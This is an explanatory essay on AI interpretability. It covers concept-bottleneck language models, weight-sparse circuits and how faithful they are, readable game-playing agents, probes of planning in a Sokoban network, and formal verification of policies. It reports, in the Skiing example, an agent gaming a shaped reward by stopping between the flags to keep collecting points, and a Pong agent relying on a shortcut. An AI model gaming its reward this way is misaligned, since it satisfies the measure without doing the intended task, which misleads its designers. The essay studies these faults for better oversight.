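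The sum is exact even if the concepts are badly chosen, because the remainder is defined as h minus the other two parts. The usefulness of the breakdown therefore depends on whether the remainder is small and the names are accurate. Guide Labs encourages a small remainder by randomly leaving it out during training. In the finished model, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the contributions to the scores. Another language model rated how well the names matched the tokens that each concept favours, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

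The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises a related objection, that training concept activity to agree with human labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't drive its decisions. The concepts do have some effect, because they enter directly into the final sum, but a concept's activity could also carry information that isn't described by its name. Guide Labs tries to prevent this by replacing the model's own concept activity with the correct labels during much of its training. The dense layers that determine which concepts activate contain about 96% of the parameters and remain as hard to interpret as those of any other transformer.

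### How much Steerling-8B gives up

Guide Labs claims that the concept module reduces accuracy by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. To measure this, it trained small models with and without the module. The models with the module did slightly worse at each computing budget, and the gap stayed roughly constant.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Training computation varied by a factor of about 17 among the ordinary models in this comparison and about 31 among the concept models. Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these models, and Guide Labs didn't train an ordinary model of that size on the same data. The fitted curves are also hard to take literally, since they imply that concept models would eventually predict better than ordinary ones. Guide Labs attributes part of this to the smallest models, in which the long list of concepts takes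 up most of the parameters.

It also compared Steerling-8B with other companies' models on seven standard tests. The table gives its averages and adds a column of averages that exclude GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Training computation (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average of seven tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
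| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs says its model, Steerling-8B, outperforms models trained with similar amounts of computation. It does outperform LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but only because of GSM8K, where a late training stage with more mathematics raised its score from 14.0 to 44.4. LLaDA, which also generates text by filling in masked tokens, scores about 10 points higher than Steerling-8B but used twice the computation. The models were trained on different data, so we can't tell from the table how much of any gap comes from the concept module.

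Even so, Steerling-8B is far more capable than the weight-sparse models, and its overhead appears to be modest. It keeps the overhead low by making only the last step readable. A person can see that the concept "dessert" raised the score of "cream", but not how the earlier layers detected that the text was about dessert. In the quotation circuit, by contrast, a researcher can follow every step from the opening quotation mark to the closing one.

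## Does a model made of readable parts become understandable as a whole?

The quotation circuit explains the model it came from only if it is faithful, that is, if the complete model closes quotations the same way the circuit does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated OpenAI's experiment on a smaller scale to test whether such circuits are faithful. The work was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

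### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori trained two-layer language models on simple stories. In the sparse models, between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 weights were nonzero. One task was to continue "when mia was at the park" with "she" and "when leo ran to the beach" with "he". Another used sentences with two names, and a third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

OpenAI's main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

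Drori then changed the first task so that the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Ordinary text doesn't follow this rule, so there is no reason for the model to contain a circuit for it. But pruning, the search for the smallest set of nodes that can do a task, found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The original task needed only about 10, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, if pruning can find a small circuit for a task the model doesn't perform, finding one for a task it does perform is weak evidence of how it performs that task.

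The circuits for real tasks had problems too, because pruning changed what some of their parts did. In the complete model, one attention head put most of its weight on the name when the model had to choose a pronoun. After pruning, the same head gave every token equal weight. The circuit still worked because the only value nodes left responded almost exclusively to names. Another node was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names in the pruned one, and a third separated questions from statements only after pruning.

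The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model on sentences whose two names always had opposite genders. In such sentences, a model can get the pronoun right by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. In many of these, the circuit gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender.

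### How a search can go wrong

Part of the problem is that, with so many possible circuits, a search guided only by task loss and circuit size can pick one that works by chance. There are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and these models have more than 1,000 nodes.

Switching nodes off can also remove an effect that was cancelling another. Suppose three nodes add 1, 3 and −3 to the lead of "she" over "he", so the complete model favours "she" by 1. Keeping only the second node raises the lead to 3. This one-node circuit looks better than the complete model, even though the third node cancels the second node's entire effect in the complete model.

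Drori found another loophole in the models' last step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning removes most of the activity in the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, and a few weak nodes can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. On the two-name task, circuits from the wider of two models then handled same-gender sentences better, but circuits from the narrower one handled them worse.

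Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. An important difference from the original study is that Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, while OpenAI's researchers set them to their average value. Drori suspects that using averages would have produced more faithful circuits but left about 100 nodes in the one for the simple pronoun task.

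This criticism is a bigger problem for Gao and colleagues' comparison of circuit sizes than for their bracket circuit. A smaller circuit is easier to read but may also leave more out, whereas the mistakes they predicted from the bracket circuit also appeared in the complete model.

### Letting an adversary choose

A commenter on Drori's post, who works on a related method, proposed a stricter test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and a program called the adversary then tries to make the loss as high as possible by switching off any of the others. In the example with three nodes, keeping only the second one fails this test, because the adversary can switch off the first and leave the third on, which reduces the lead to zero. Keeping the first two works, since the lead is then at least 1 whether the third is on or off. The commenter would make the adversary use one plan for a whole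 batch of examples, because otherwise it could make even a faithful circuit fail by exploiting random noise in each example.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used such an adversary on a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, each of which reads one pattern of activity and writes one pattern, and used these as nodes instead of neurons. They trained these components so that only a few matter on any given input and the rest can be switched off in nearly any combination.

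For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "lost". Ordinary pruning found six components that raised that probability to 90%. They form two paths that are easy to explain. One carries the princess's gender to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The same six components also worked for "The lady lost her crown". But when the adversary chose which of the other components to switch off, the probability fell below 0.05%.

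A milder remedy, switching off random subsets during pruning, left 14 components, which failed just as badly. Pruning against the adversary left 150 components, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 44%, so even this larger graph is incomplete.

The six components are a real part of the computation, because they correspond almost exactly to the strongest paths in the 150-component graph. They are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress the computations that would predict other words. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand the complete graph. The six-component account may be enough to answer a question such as "how does the gender reach the pronoun?", but it would be a poor basis for claiming that nothing else affects the model's answer.

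However, the strict test has no natural stopping point, because a stronger adversary can break a larger circuit. The researchers found that their whole decomposition became much less robust as they gave the adversary more steps. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a description that covers extremely rare combinations would have to be very long.

### Which circuit counts as the explanation?

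A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour may be only one of several that do. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* examines this problem in the models trained on mathematical proofs. A dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but much of this agreement disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. When they compared connections instead of heads, the overlap was low, sometimes close to chance.

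Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a related problem when they extracted circuits from five ordinary language models for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. When the nodes were whole attention heads and MLPs, the circuits were consistent across examples. With one extraction method, 89% of the nodes in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. But the circuits were not specific to a task. On average, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit.

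When the nodes were single neurons, the circuits were specific but not consistent, and the 89% fell to about 4%. The extraction method also had a large effect. When the nodes were heads and MLPs, the circuits that two methods produced for the same task were less similar than the circuits that one method produced for different tasks. A single circuit may therefore reflect the extraction method as much as the model.

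Drori expected graphs built from transcoders to be more faithful, since their pruning does not directly optimise the model's final predictions. But transcoders can also misrepresent how a model computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small model whose true computation the researchers knew. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output, so its explanation would predict the model's behaviour but hide the intermediate steps.

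### Reading one weight at a time

One way to avoid pruning is to study each part across all kinds of text without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do this for single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one nonzero weight to zero and record the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model uses these passages to write up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python test such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

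Two checks decide whether a description fits:

recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight restored only where the test is true) / (rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

inverse = the same quantity with the weight restored only where the test is false

Restoring one weight in OpenAI's sparse model only at "import" and "from" undid 100% of the damage (the recovery), while restoring it everywhere else undid none (the inverse). A weight passes if recovery is at least 75% and the inverse is at most 25%. A description that applied at every position would meet both conditions and explain nothing, so a description may apply to no more than half of all positions.

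The researchers sampled weights from the MLP layers of four models. They first scored each description on one new piece of text, then on ten more to remove lucky results.

| Model | Readable weights, one new text | Readable weights, ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
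| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the results of the easier check. The stricter check gives lower figures but a larger relative gap between sparse and dense models. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories.

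The result is good evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to describe. It doesn't show that most of a sparse model is readable, because at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter check. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters have an explanation, but their count includes all the weights that are zero. Using a different language model to write the descriptions also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

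Some failures may come from the descriptions rather than the weights. The tests cover only the current token and a few of its neighbours, so they can't check whether a phrase refers to a person or track something over a long passage. For example, one weight in the quotation circuit helps prevent the model from closing a string too early. A test of the current token alone scored −0.98 for this weight, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the test also covered the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Even a successful description explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

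Reading the weights can also show that a reasonable name for a neuron is incomplete. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect speech verbs, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 strongest. Six raise its activity at speech verbs. Three lower it at verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it at "would" and "could". Seven respond to punctuation, and the other three have narrower effects. The name "speech-verb detector" summarizes the usual combined effect of these weights, but predicting how the neuron would behave if one of them changed requires a fuller account, with dozens of descriptions for this neuron alone.

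### Where a node's name comes from

Bayesian networks seem to avoid this work for variables the agent observes, because those nodes have names from the start. A node for a measured protein represents that protein whatever the model learns, and equations in AXIOM tie an object's position to particular pixels.

Hidden variables are different, because the agent has to infer their values. Suppose a designer adds a hidden variable z to the ball game, with four states for free flight, wall bounce, paddle bounce and miss. The probability of an observation is

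P(observation) = Σ P(z) × P(observation | z), summed over the four states

Swapping all the numbers between two states leaves the sum unchanged, so all 4! = 24 ways to assign the four names fit the data equally well. A person has to name each state by looking at what it does.

A worse possibility is that none of the 24 assignments is right. The learner divides the data in whatever way predicts them best, which may not be the way the designer had in mind. Bounces are rare, so a learner with only two states might predict better by separating fast balls from slow ones. If the designer has already labelled the variable "about to bounce", the diagram will look readable but be wrong, a problem dense networks avoid because they don't come with such labels.

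Designers can fix some of a hidden variable's probabilities by hand, or train it on human-labelled examples, as Guide Labs did with its concepts. They can also test the variable's name as a prediction. A state that means "about to bounce" should become likely whenever a ball approaches a wall, at any speed, and stay unlikely while the ball is in the middle of the screen. The recovery and inverse checks would work here too, with the state switched off everywhere except near walls.

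A correct name can still mislead a reader who ignores the rest of the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a simple formula that predicts the risk of flu. People at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, so the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age or a weak immune system, even though "vaccinated" means the same thing in either case.

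### Too many parts to hold in mind

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. He points out that a very deep decision tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a small neural network.

Simulatability can refer to a whole model or to a single decision, and a single decision can be easy to work through even if the model is enormous. A decision tree with 20 levels has up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 endings, but any one decision takes at most 20 questions. An engineer could easily check why the agent pushed the paddle left once. To be sure that the agent never pushes the wrong way, the engineer would need to check every ending or find a mathematical shortcut.

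In a large graph, even one decision can be hard to follow. If each node has three parents and no two nodes share one, a node depends on 3 nodes one step back, 9 two steps back and 27 three steps back, for a total of 9,840 over eight steps. In a network of 10,000 well-named variables, one answer could therefore depend on nearly all of them, even though no single table has more than a few rows. Shared parents reduce the number, as do independences that cut off parts of the graph once the agent has observed certain variables, but neither guarantees that the explanation will be short.

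When Gao and colleagues posted their work on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale. He expected the circuitry for an agent's high-level goals and principles to involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The graph of 150 components for one pronoun suggests scaling is a serious problem. Researchers can use language models to label thousands of parts, but someone still has to combine the labels into an account of what the agent will do.

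### What people do with a readable model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people benefit from a small, transparent model. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a simple formula. The formula used two features of an apartment for some participants and eight for others. In each group, some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The researchers kept the predictions the same across versions, so only the presentation varied.

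Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, but they did not follow the model's predictions more closely when making their own estimates.

But people who could see the weights were worse than people who couldn't at noticing and correcting the formula's large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The extra information probably distracted them from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, pointing out the unusual features largely removed this disadvantage.

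An expert looking for an agent's faults might use the weights much better than these participants, who were not engineers and had little time with each apartment. But the formula was about as readable as a model can be, and seeing it still did not help people catch its mistakes. The experiment distinguishes predicting a model's output from recognizing that it is wrong, which also requires knowledge of the world the model describes.

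### Is the domain to blame?

The explanations so far attribute the difficulty to the model or its readers, but 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to something else. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) replies to people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns about the dangers of advanced AI. These critics point out that nobody can read the huge grids of numbers in a trained network and conclude that researchers should build AI from something else.

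1a3orn argues from past attempts, while accepting that they are not proof. Evolution produced intelligence only by connecting large numbers of simple units, and within a few years neural networks beat hand-designed systems for vision, speech and translation that had taken decades of work. Dense networks are also relatively easy to study among the connected systems known to work, because their units update in step and anyone can copy the weights or read them exactly. In a brain, signals arrive at irregular times and even measuring the strength of one connection is hard.

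1a3orn argues that a network is hard to understand mostly because of what it has learned. A model of all human text has to represent everything people write about, including things that don't exist. 1a3orn therefore expects any system that predicts text as well as a transformer to be very hard to understand at first, whatever parts it is made of, and thinks calls for a readable alternative distract people with an option that probably doesn't exist.

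Newer evidence contradicts the strongest version of this claim, that architecture has almost nothing to do with opacity. Drori's two models learned the same stories, but the share of weights with a reliable description was about six times higher in the sparse one. Cammarata reports that an image network became much easier to read when he changed its architecture but kept the same training data. Weight-sparse networks only partly refute the argument, because they are still matrices trained by gradient descent, and 1a3orn allows that such systems could become more readable. The prediction about highly capable models also stands, because nobody has built a readable model that matches the best transformers.

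People may be able to understand parts of a model even when its domain is too large to understand as a whole. A reader can find an encyclopedia's article on penguins without studying the one on chess, though no one can hold the whole encyclopedia in mind. The size of the domain sets a lower limit on the length of a complete description, but how easily someone can find and check one part depends on how the model is organised, which designers can partly control.

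### Readable goals with an unreadable world model

One reply to 1a3orn accepts that a capable world model will be hard to read but argues that the rest of the agent could still be readable. A designer could build the world model, the goals and the decision rule as separate parts. The rule might be one line, "choose the action with the highest expected score", and the goals might be a short list of what earns or loses points. A person could then read the agent's goals without reading everything it knows. A single large transformer isn't designed with these separate parts, so researchers would have to find where its goals are, if they have a definite location.

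AXIOM's explicit planning formula and DreamerV3's separate networks each help make the agent partly understandable as a whole, although DreamerV3's separation shows only where each job is done, not how.

The weak point of this design is the connection between the parts. For a goal such as "keep the ball in play", some node in the world model has to represent the ball. If that node responds to any round object, the agent will pursue the wrong thing even though its written goal looks correct. The rule "don't harm anyone" is readable, but it depends on an unreadable prediction of harm, where most of the difficulty now lies.

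A readable goal doesn't make behaviour predictable either. A chess program's goal is simple, yet strong players cannot predict its moves. The design could reduce how much people have to read, because they would need to check only the world-model nodes used in the goals. In the ball game, those might be the ball, the paddle and the score. For an agent that acts among people, they would include concepts like consent and injury, which are much harder to define and test.

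## What do readable parts let people predict, correct or verify?

Engineers usually need to find out why an agent fails, change one thing it does, or prove that it will never do something harmful, and they rarely need to understand the whole agent to do so. Readable parts have helped with these three tasks in small games, but engineers can now do some of the same work on dense networks.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

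*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing agents called SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck is a layer in which every value has a name, and later layers receive only those values. A SCoBot has two such layers in a row. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate quantities such as distances and speeds from that list. The policy that uses these quantities starts as a small dense network, which the VIPER algorithm then copies into a decision tree.

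In Pong, the agent and a computer opponent each move a paddle up and down at opposite sides of the screen. Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's tests at one moment of play and saw that its choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. It could do this because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

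To confirm the fault, the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it playing. The scores of the SCoBot and of convolutional networks trained on the game's images fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, a popular tool for marking the parts of an image that most affect a decision, had not revealed the fault in the networks. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for a sensible player. The maps showed that the opponent mattered but not what the network used it for, whereas the question in the tree showed the exact quantity used.

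Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. Its average score in ordinary Pong was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the correction and 16.4 for the convolutional network. The correction therefore did not lower the ordinary score, but that score alone would not have revealed the original problem.

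The tree helped more with diagnosing the fault than with repairing it. The researchers changed the agent's input rather than its rules, then repeated the training, which took about six hours. A designer could do much the same for a network that learns from images by hiding the opponent's paddle during training, but would first have to suspect the fault. Researchers had not noticed it in about a decade of using Pong as a standard test.

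Named quantities also make it easy to write extra rewards, but those rewards can still be poorly designed. In the game Skiing, the player should pass between pairs of flags but receives points for doing so only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the agent's distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and keep collecting this reward. After the researchers also added a reward for speed, the agent averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for people.

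### Easier games that trained agents fail

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on many more Atari games. They changed values in a game's memory to make versions that people should find no harder than the original. In Freeway, for instance, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the altered version all the cars stand still.

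Every type of agent did worse on average in the altered games. IMPALA, the strongest of the dense networks, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also gave to people. About 130 people practised the original games and then played the altered ones. They did better in 13 games and worse in two. The gap between people and agents is probably smaller in general, because the researchers picked changes that most of the agents had handled badly.

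SCoBots' scores fell the least, by about 20% overall, but still dropped by 30% or more in 6 of the 15 games. New colours barely affected the scores of agents that worked from lists of objects, but most changes to the gameplay lowered them sharply. A readable policy can rely on the same shortcuts as a dense one, and a shortcut stays until somebody reads the relevant rule and recognises it as a mistake.

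Such tests should become easier to run, because *JAXtari* (2026) describes a version of the Atari games that researchers can edit directly in code and that also supplies the list of objects. An altered game can show that an agent has a fault, but not which part causes it. Researchers can also read the parts first and predict faults from them, as Gao and colleagues did when they used a circuit for counting brackets to predict mistakes that the complete model then made.

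Wang and colleagues proposed a way to interpret small dense policies while a robot is running. They fitted decision trees to single neurons, but these trees need the robot's true state, which its sensors may not reveal during use. They therefore trained a second program to infer the path through a neuron's tree from the neuron's activity. The path describes what the robot is probably doing. These descriptions tended to be shorter for networks that separated behaviours into different neurons, according to one measure of separation. Two other measures showed little or no relation to length.

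### Editing a rule

If an agent's behaviour depends on a written rule, an engineer can change the behaviour by changing the rule. However, rules for single joystick moves soon become too numerous to read, so Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, used rules only to choose between skills. Their system, NEXUS, plays games such as Seaquest, in which a submarine has to shoot enemies and surface for oxygen. Shooting and surfacing are separate skills, and each is a dense network with its own reward. A language model wrote the rewards from the game's manual.

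In the most readable version of NEXUS, no two rules can apply at once, so each choice of skill comes from a single rule. An engineer who wants the submarine to surface earlier can raise the oxygen threshold in one line of code. The edit doesn't affect how the submarine steers on the way up, because that depends on the weights of the surfacing skill.

Strict rules work less well when oxygen is low and an enemy is close. Another version therefore lets several conditions be true together, and a trained network picks from the skills they allow:

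chosen skill = the skill with the highest predicted score, among those whose condition is true

The rules still prevent a skill from running while its condition is false, but the reason for picking one allowed skill over another is now inside a network. Emunds and colleagues report that NEXUS agents followed the goals in the game manuals more closely than ordinary dense agents did and coped better with simplified games. They tested two Atari games and Crafter, a small survival game, and gave every agent a list of objects instead of images.

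### Plans inside a Sokoban network

An engineer can change a dense agent's internal activity while it runs, even though the agent has no rule to edit. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. The network had learned from rewards over 250 million moves, without being given a world model. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

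Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans would keep track of two facts about each square: the direction of the agent's next step onto it, and the direction of the next push that moves a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). To look for them, the researchers trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers:

score of value k = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for one square, wₖ is a list of weights for value k, and the value with the highest score is the probe's answer. A probe has only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes given the board instead of the network's activity did far worse, so the information came mainly from the network's computation.

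The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles the network began planning a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the extra updates made the decoded plans better predictions of its later actions.

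A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one of the boxes. The network normally chose the short one. To change its choice, they added a probe's weights to the activity at selected squares:

new g = g + wₖ

The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route. For comparison, they also added random lists of numbers of about the same size.

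| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plans also switched to the long route, at least in the examples Bush and colleagues show. This is good evidence that the network acts on these plans, and it means people can predict and redirect some of a dense agent's behaviour several moves ahead.

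The method is less convenient than editing a rule. The researchers had to repeat the change along the short route at every step, and the change applied only to squares they had picked by hand in levels they had designed. An engineer who raises an oxygen threshold in NEXUS changes the agent's choices in every later game. The probes also find only what researchers think to look for, and this network was unusually easy to search because its layers have the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

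### A sparse autoencoder on a rule-learning agent

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that has to work out a rule during play. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the player puts objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move without explaining why. Tan and colleagues trained a small transformer on two rules:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
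|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes in the same bucket under both rules, so a single move identifies the rule. A perfect player would guess one rule, switch if the first move was wrong, and average half a mistake per board. In the games that Tan and colleagues show, the agent plays this way even though its weights no longer change, so it must be using the record of earlier moves in its input.

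They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activity at the moments it chose a move. Some dictionary entries matched recognisable steps in the strategy. One was active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, which succeeded about half the time, as expected for a first guess. Another was active when the agent correctly put a square in bucket 2.

For each shape and each bucket, Tan and colleagues picked out the entries that were right at least 80% of the time. At least one such entry was active on 78.5% of the decisions with the matching shape and on 100% of those with the matching bucket. But as groups, the entries were right only 72% of the time for shapes and 51% for buckets, because pooling entries also pools their false alarms. Suppose ten entries for a shape are all active on the same 80 decisions with that shape, and each is also active on 20 other decisions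 where the shape is different and no other entry is active. Each entry is right 80% of the time, but the group is right on only 80 of 280 decisions, or 29%.

A more basic limit is that the labels describe the move the agent chose, which anyone can see without looking inside the network. The autoencoder's training also rewarded entries that helped predict the agent's moves, so some match was almost guaranteed. Tan and colleagues did not test for an entry that represents the rule itself, regardless of shape, or change any entry to see whether the agent would switch rules. Their study shows that this small network's activity corresponds to steps of a known strategy, but Bush and colleagues have much better evidence that their network uses what they decoded.

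### Proving that a tree never misses

Testing can find mistakes but can't show that there are none. A small decision tree can sometimes be proved to have none, because it divides all situations into a limited number of regions and takes the same action throughout each one.

Suppose a ball is falling towards a known landing point, and d is the distance from the centre of the paddle to that point, positive if the point is to the right. The paddle moves 3 units per step and catches any ball within 4 units of its centre. The tree has three endings:

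if d > 2, push right, so the new d is d − 3

if d < −2, push left, so the new d is d + 3

otherwise, leave the paddle alone

Three cases cover the infinitely many values of d. If d is above 2, one push brings it closer to zero and can't take it past −1. The same holds on the other side, and in the middle the ball is already within reach. On a screen 40 units wide, the paddle needs at most 13 steps to bring d into the middle range, so if every ball takes at least 13 steps to fall, the paddle never misses.

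A smaller threshold can invalidate the proof. If the tree moves the paddle whenever d is more than 1 from zero, a paddle that starts at d = 1.2 keeps alternating between 1.2 and −1.8. A paddle that reaches only 1.5 units would then miss a ball that lands when d is −1.8.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama found a very similar fault when they verified one of VIPER's trees. They used a program called a solver to check, from the tree and the equations of a simplified Pong, whether the agent could ever lose. The solver found a starting position near the right edge from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. After they made the paddle slightly longer, the solver proved that the tree never loses. They also proved that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart when the pole starts close to upright. In both tasks, the trees scored as well as the networks they had copied.

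A solver can work with a tree too long for a person to read, but larger trees and longer games multiply the cases. A tree with three endings gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 sequences of endings over 13 steps. Most can't occur in the example, and a good solver rules out large groups of them at once.

### Verifying a dense policy

A verifier for a dense network starts from a range of possible inputs and calculates a range for each unit in turn. Take this small network:

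y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

If x is between 0 and 2, the first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1. Treating the terms separately gives a range for y from −1 to 2, which isn't enough to prove that y is never negative. The verifier can then split the inputs at x = 1. Below 1, the second term is zero, so y equals x. Above 1, both terms are positive and y is 1. Together, the two cases prove that y is never negative.

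Each split decides whether one unit is on or off, so a network with 300 such units could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) cases. In practice, most splits are unnecessary. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested an early verifier, Reluplex, on networks of this size that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that several of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft approaches from directly ahead within a stated range. They also found a counterexample to a different requirement.

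Verifiers have improved a lot since then. One called α,β-CROWN calculates ranges on graphics processors and can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. For networks that large, verifiers usually check a narrow property, such as whether any tiny change to one particular picture would change the network's answer. Proofs about an agent's behaviour over time still involve much smaller networks. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses α,β-CROWN to prove that dense controllers bring a simulated pendulum and a simple flying robot to rest from any starting point within a certain region.

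A policy therefore doesn't have to be readable for someone to prove things about it, although trees usually make the proof easier. Readable inputs may matter more. "The paddle never moves away from the ball" is a short formula if the inputs are the positions of the paddle and the ball. If the inputs are pixels, the engineer first has to define which images contain a ball on the left, which is as hard as building the perception system. The proof about VIPER's tree also relied on readable inputs, because its simplified Pong supplied positions. Every such proof also assumes that the equations of the environment are correct, which is safe for a computer game but not for a road.

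### When a node carries more than its name

All of these uses depend on a named node representing the concept it is named after. The main way this fails is concept leakage, in which the node also carries other information that later layers have learned to use.

Correcting a readable value can cause a mistake even when the correction is right according to the value's label. Suppose a network takes the screen as input and outputs the probability that the ball is to the left of the paddle. For balls on the left, it learns to output 0.9 when the ball is moving fast and 0.8 when it is moving slowly. A person would read both values as "yes", but the policy can respond to the difference and push harder at 0.9. If an engineer saw 0.8 and corrected it to 1 because the ball is on the left, the agent would respond as if a slow ball were fast.

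Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained one node to recognise the digit 4 and another to recognise 5. Both nodes should be off for every other digit, but a later network could use their exact values to tell whether those digits were odd or even better than chance.

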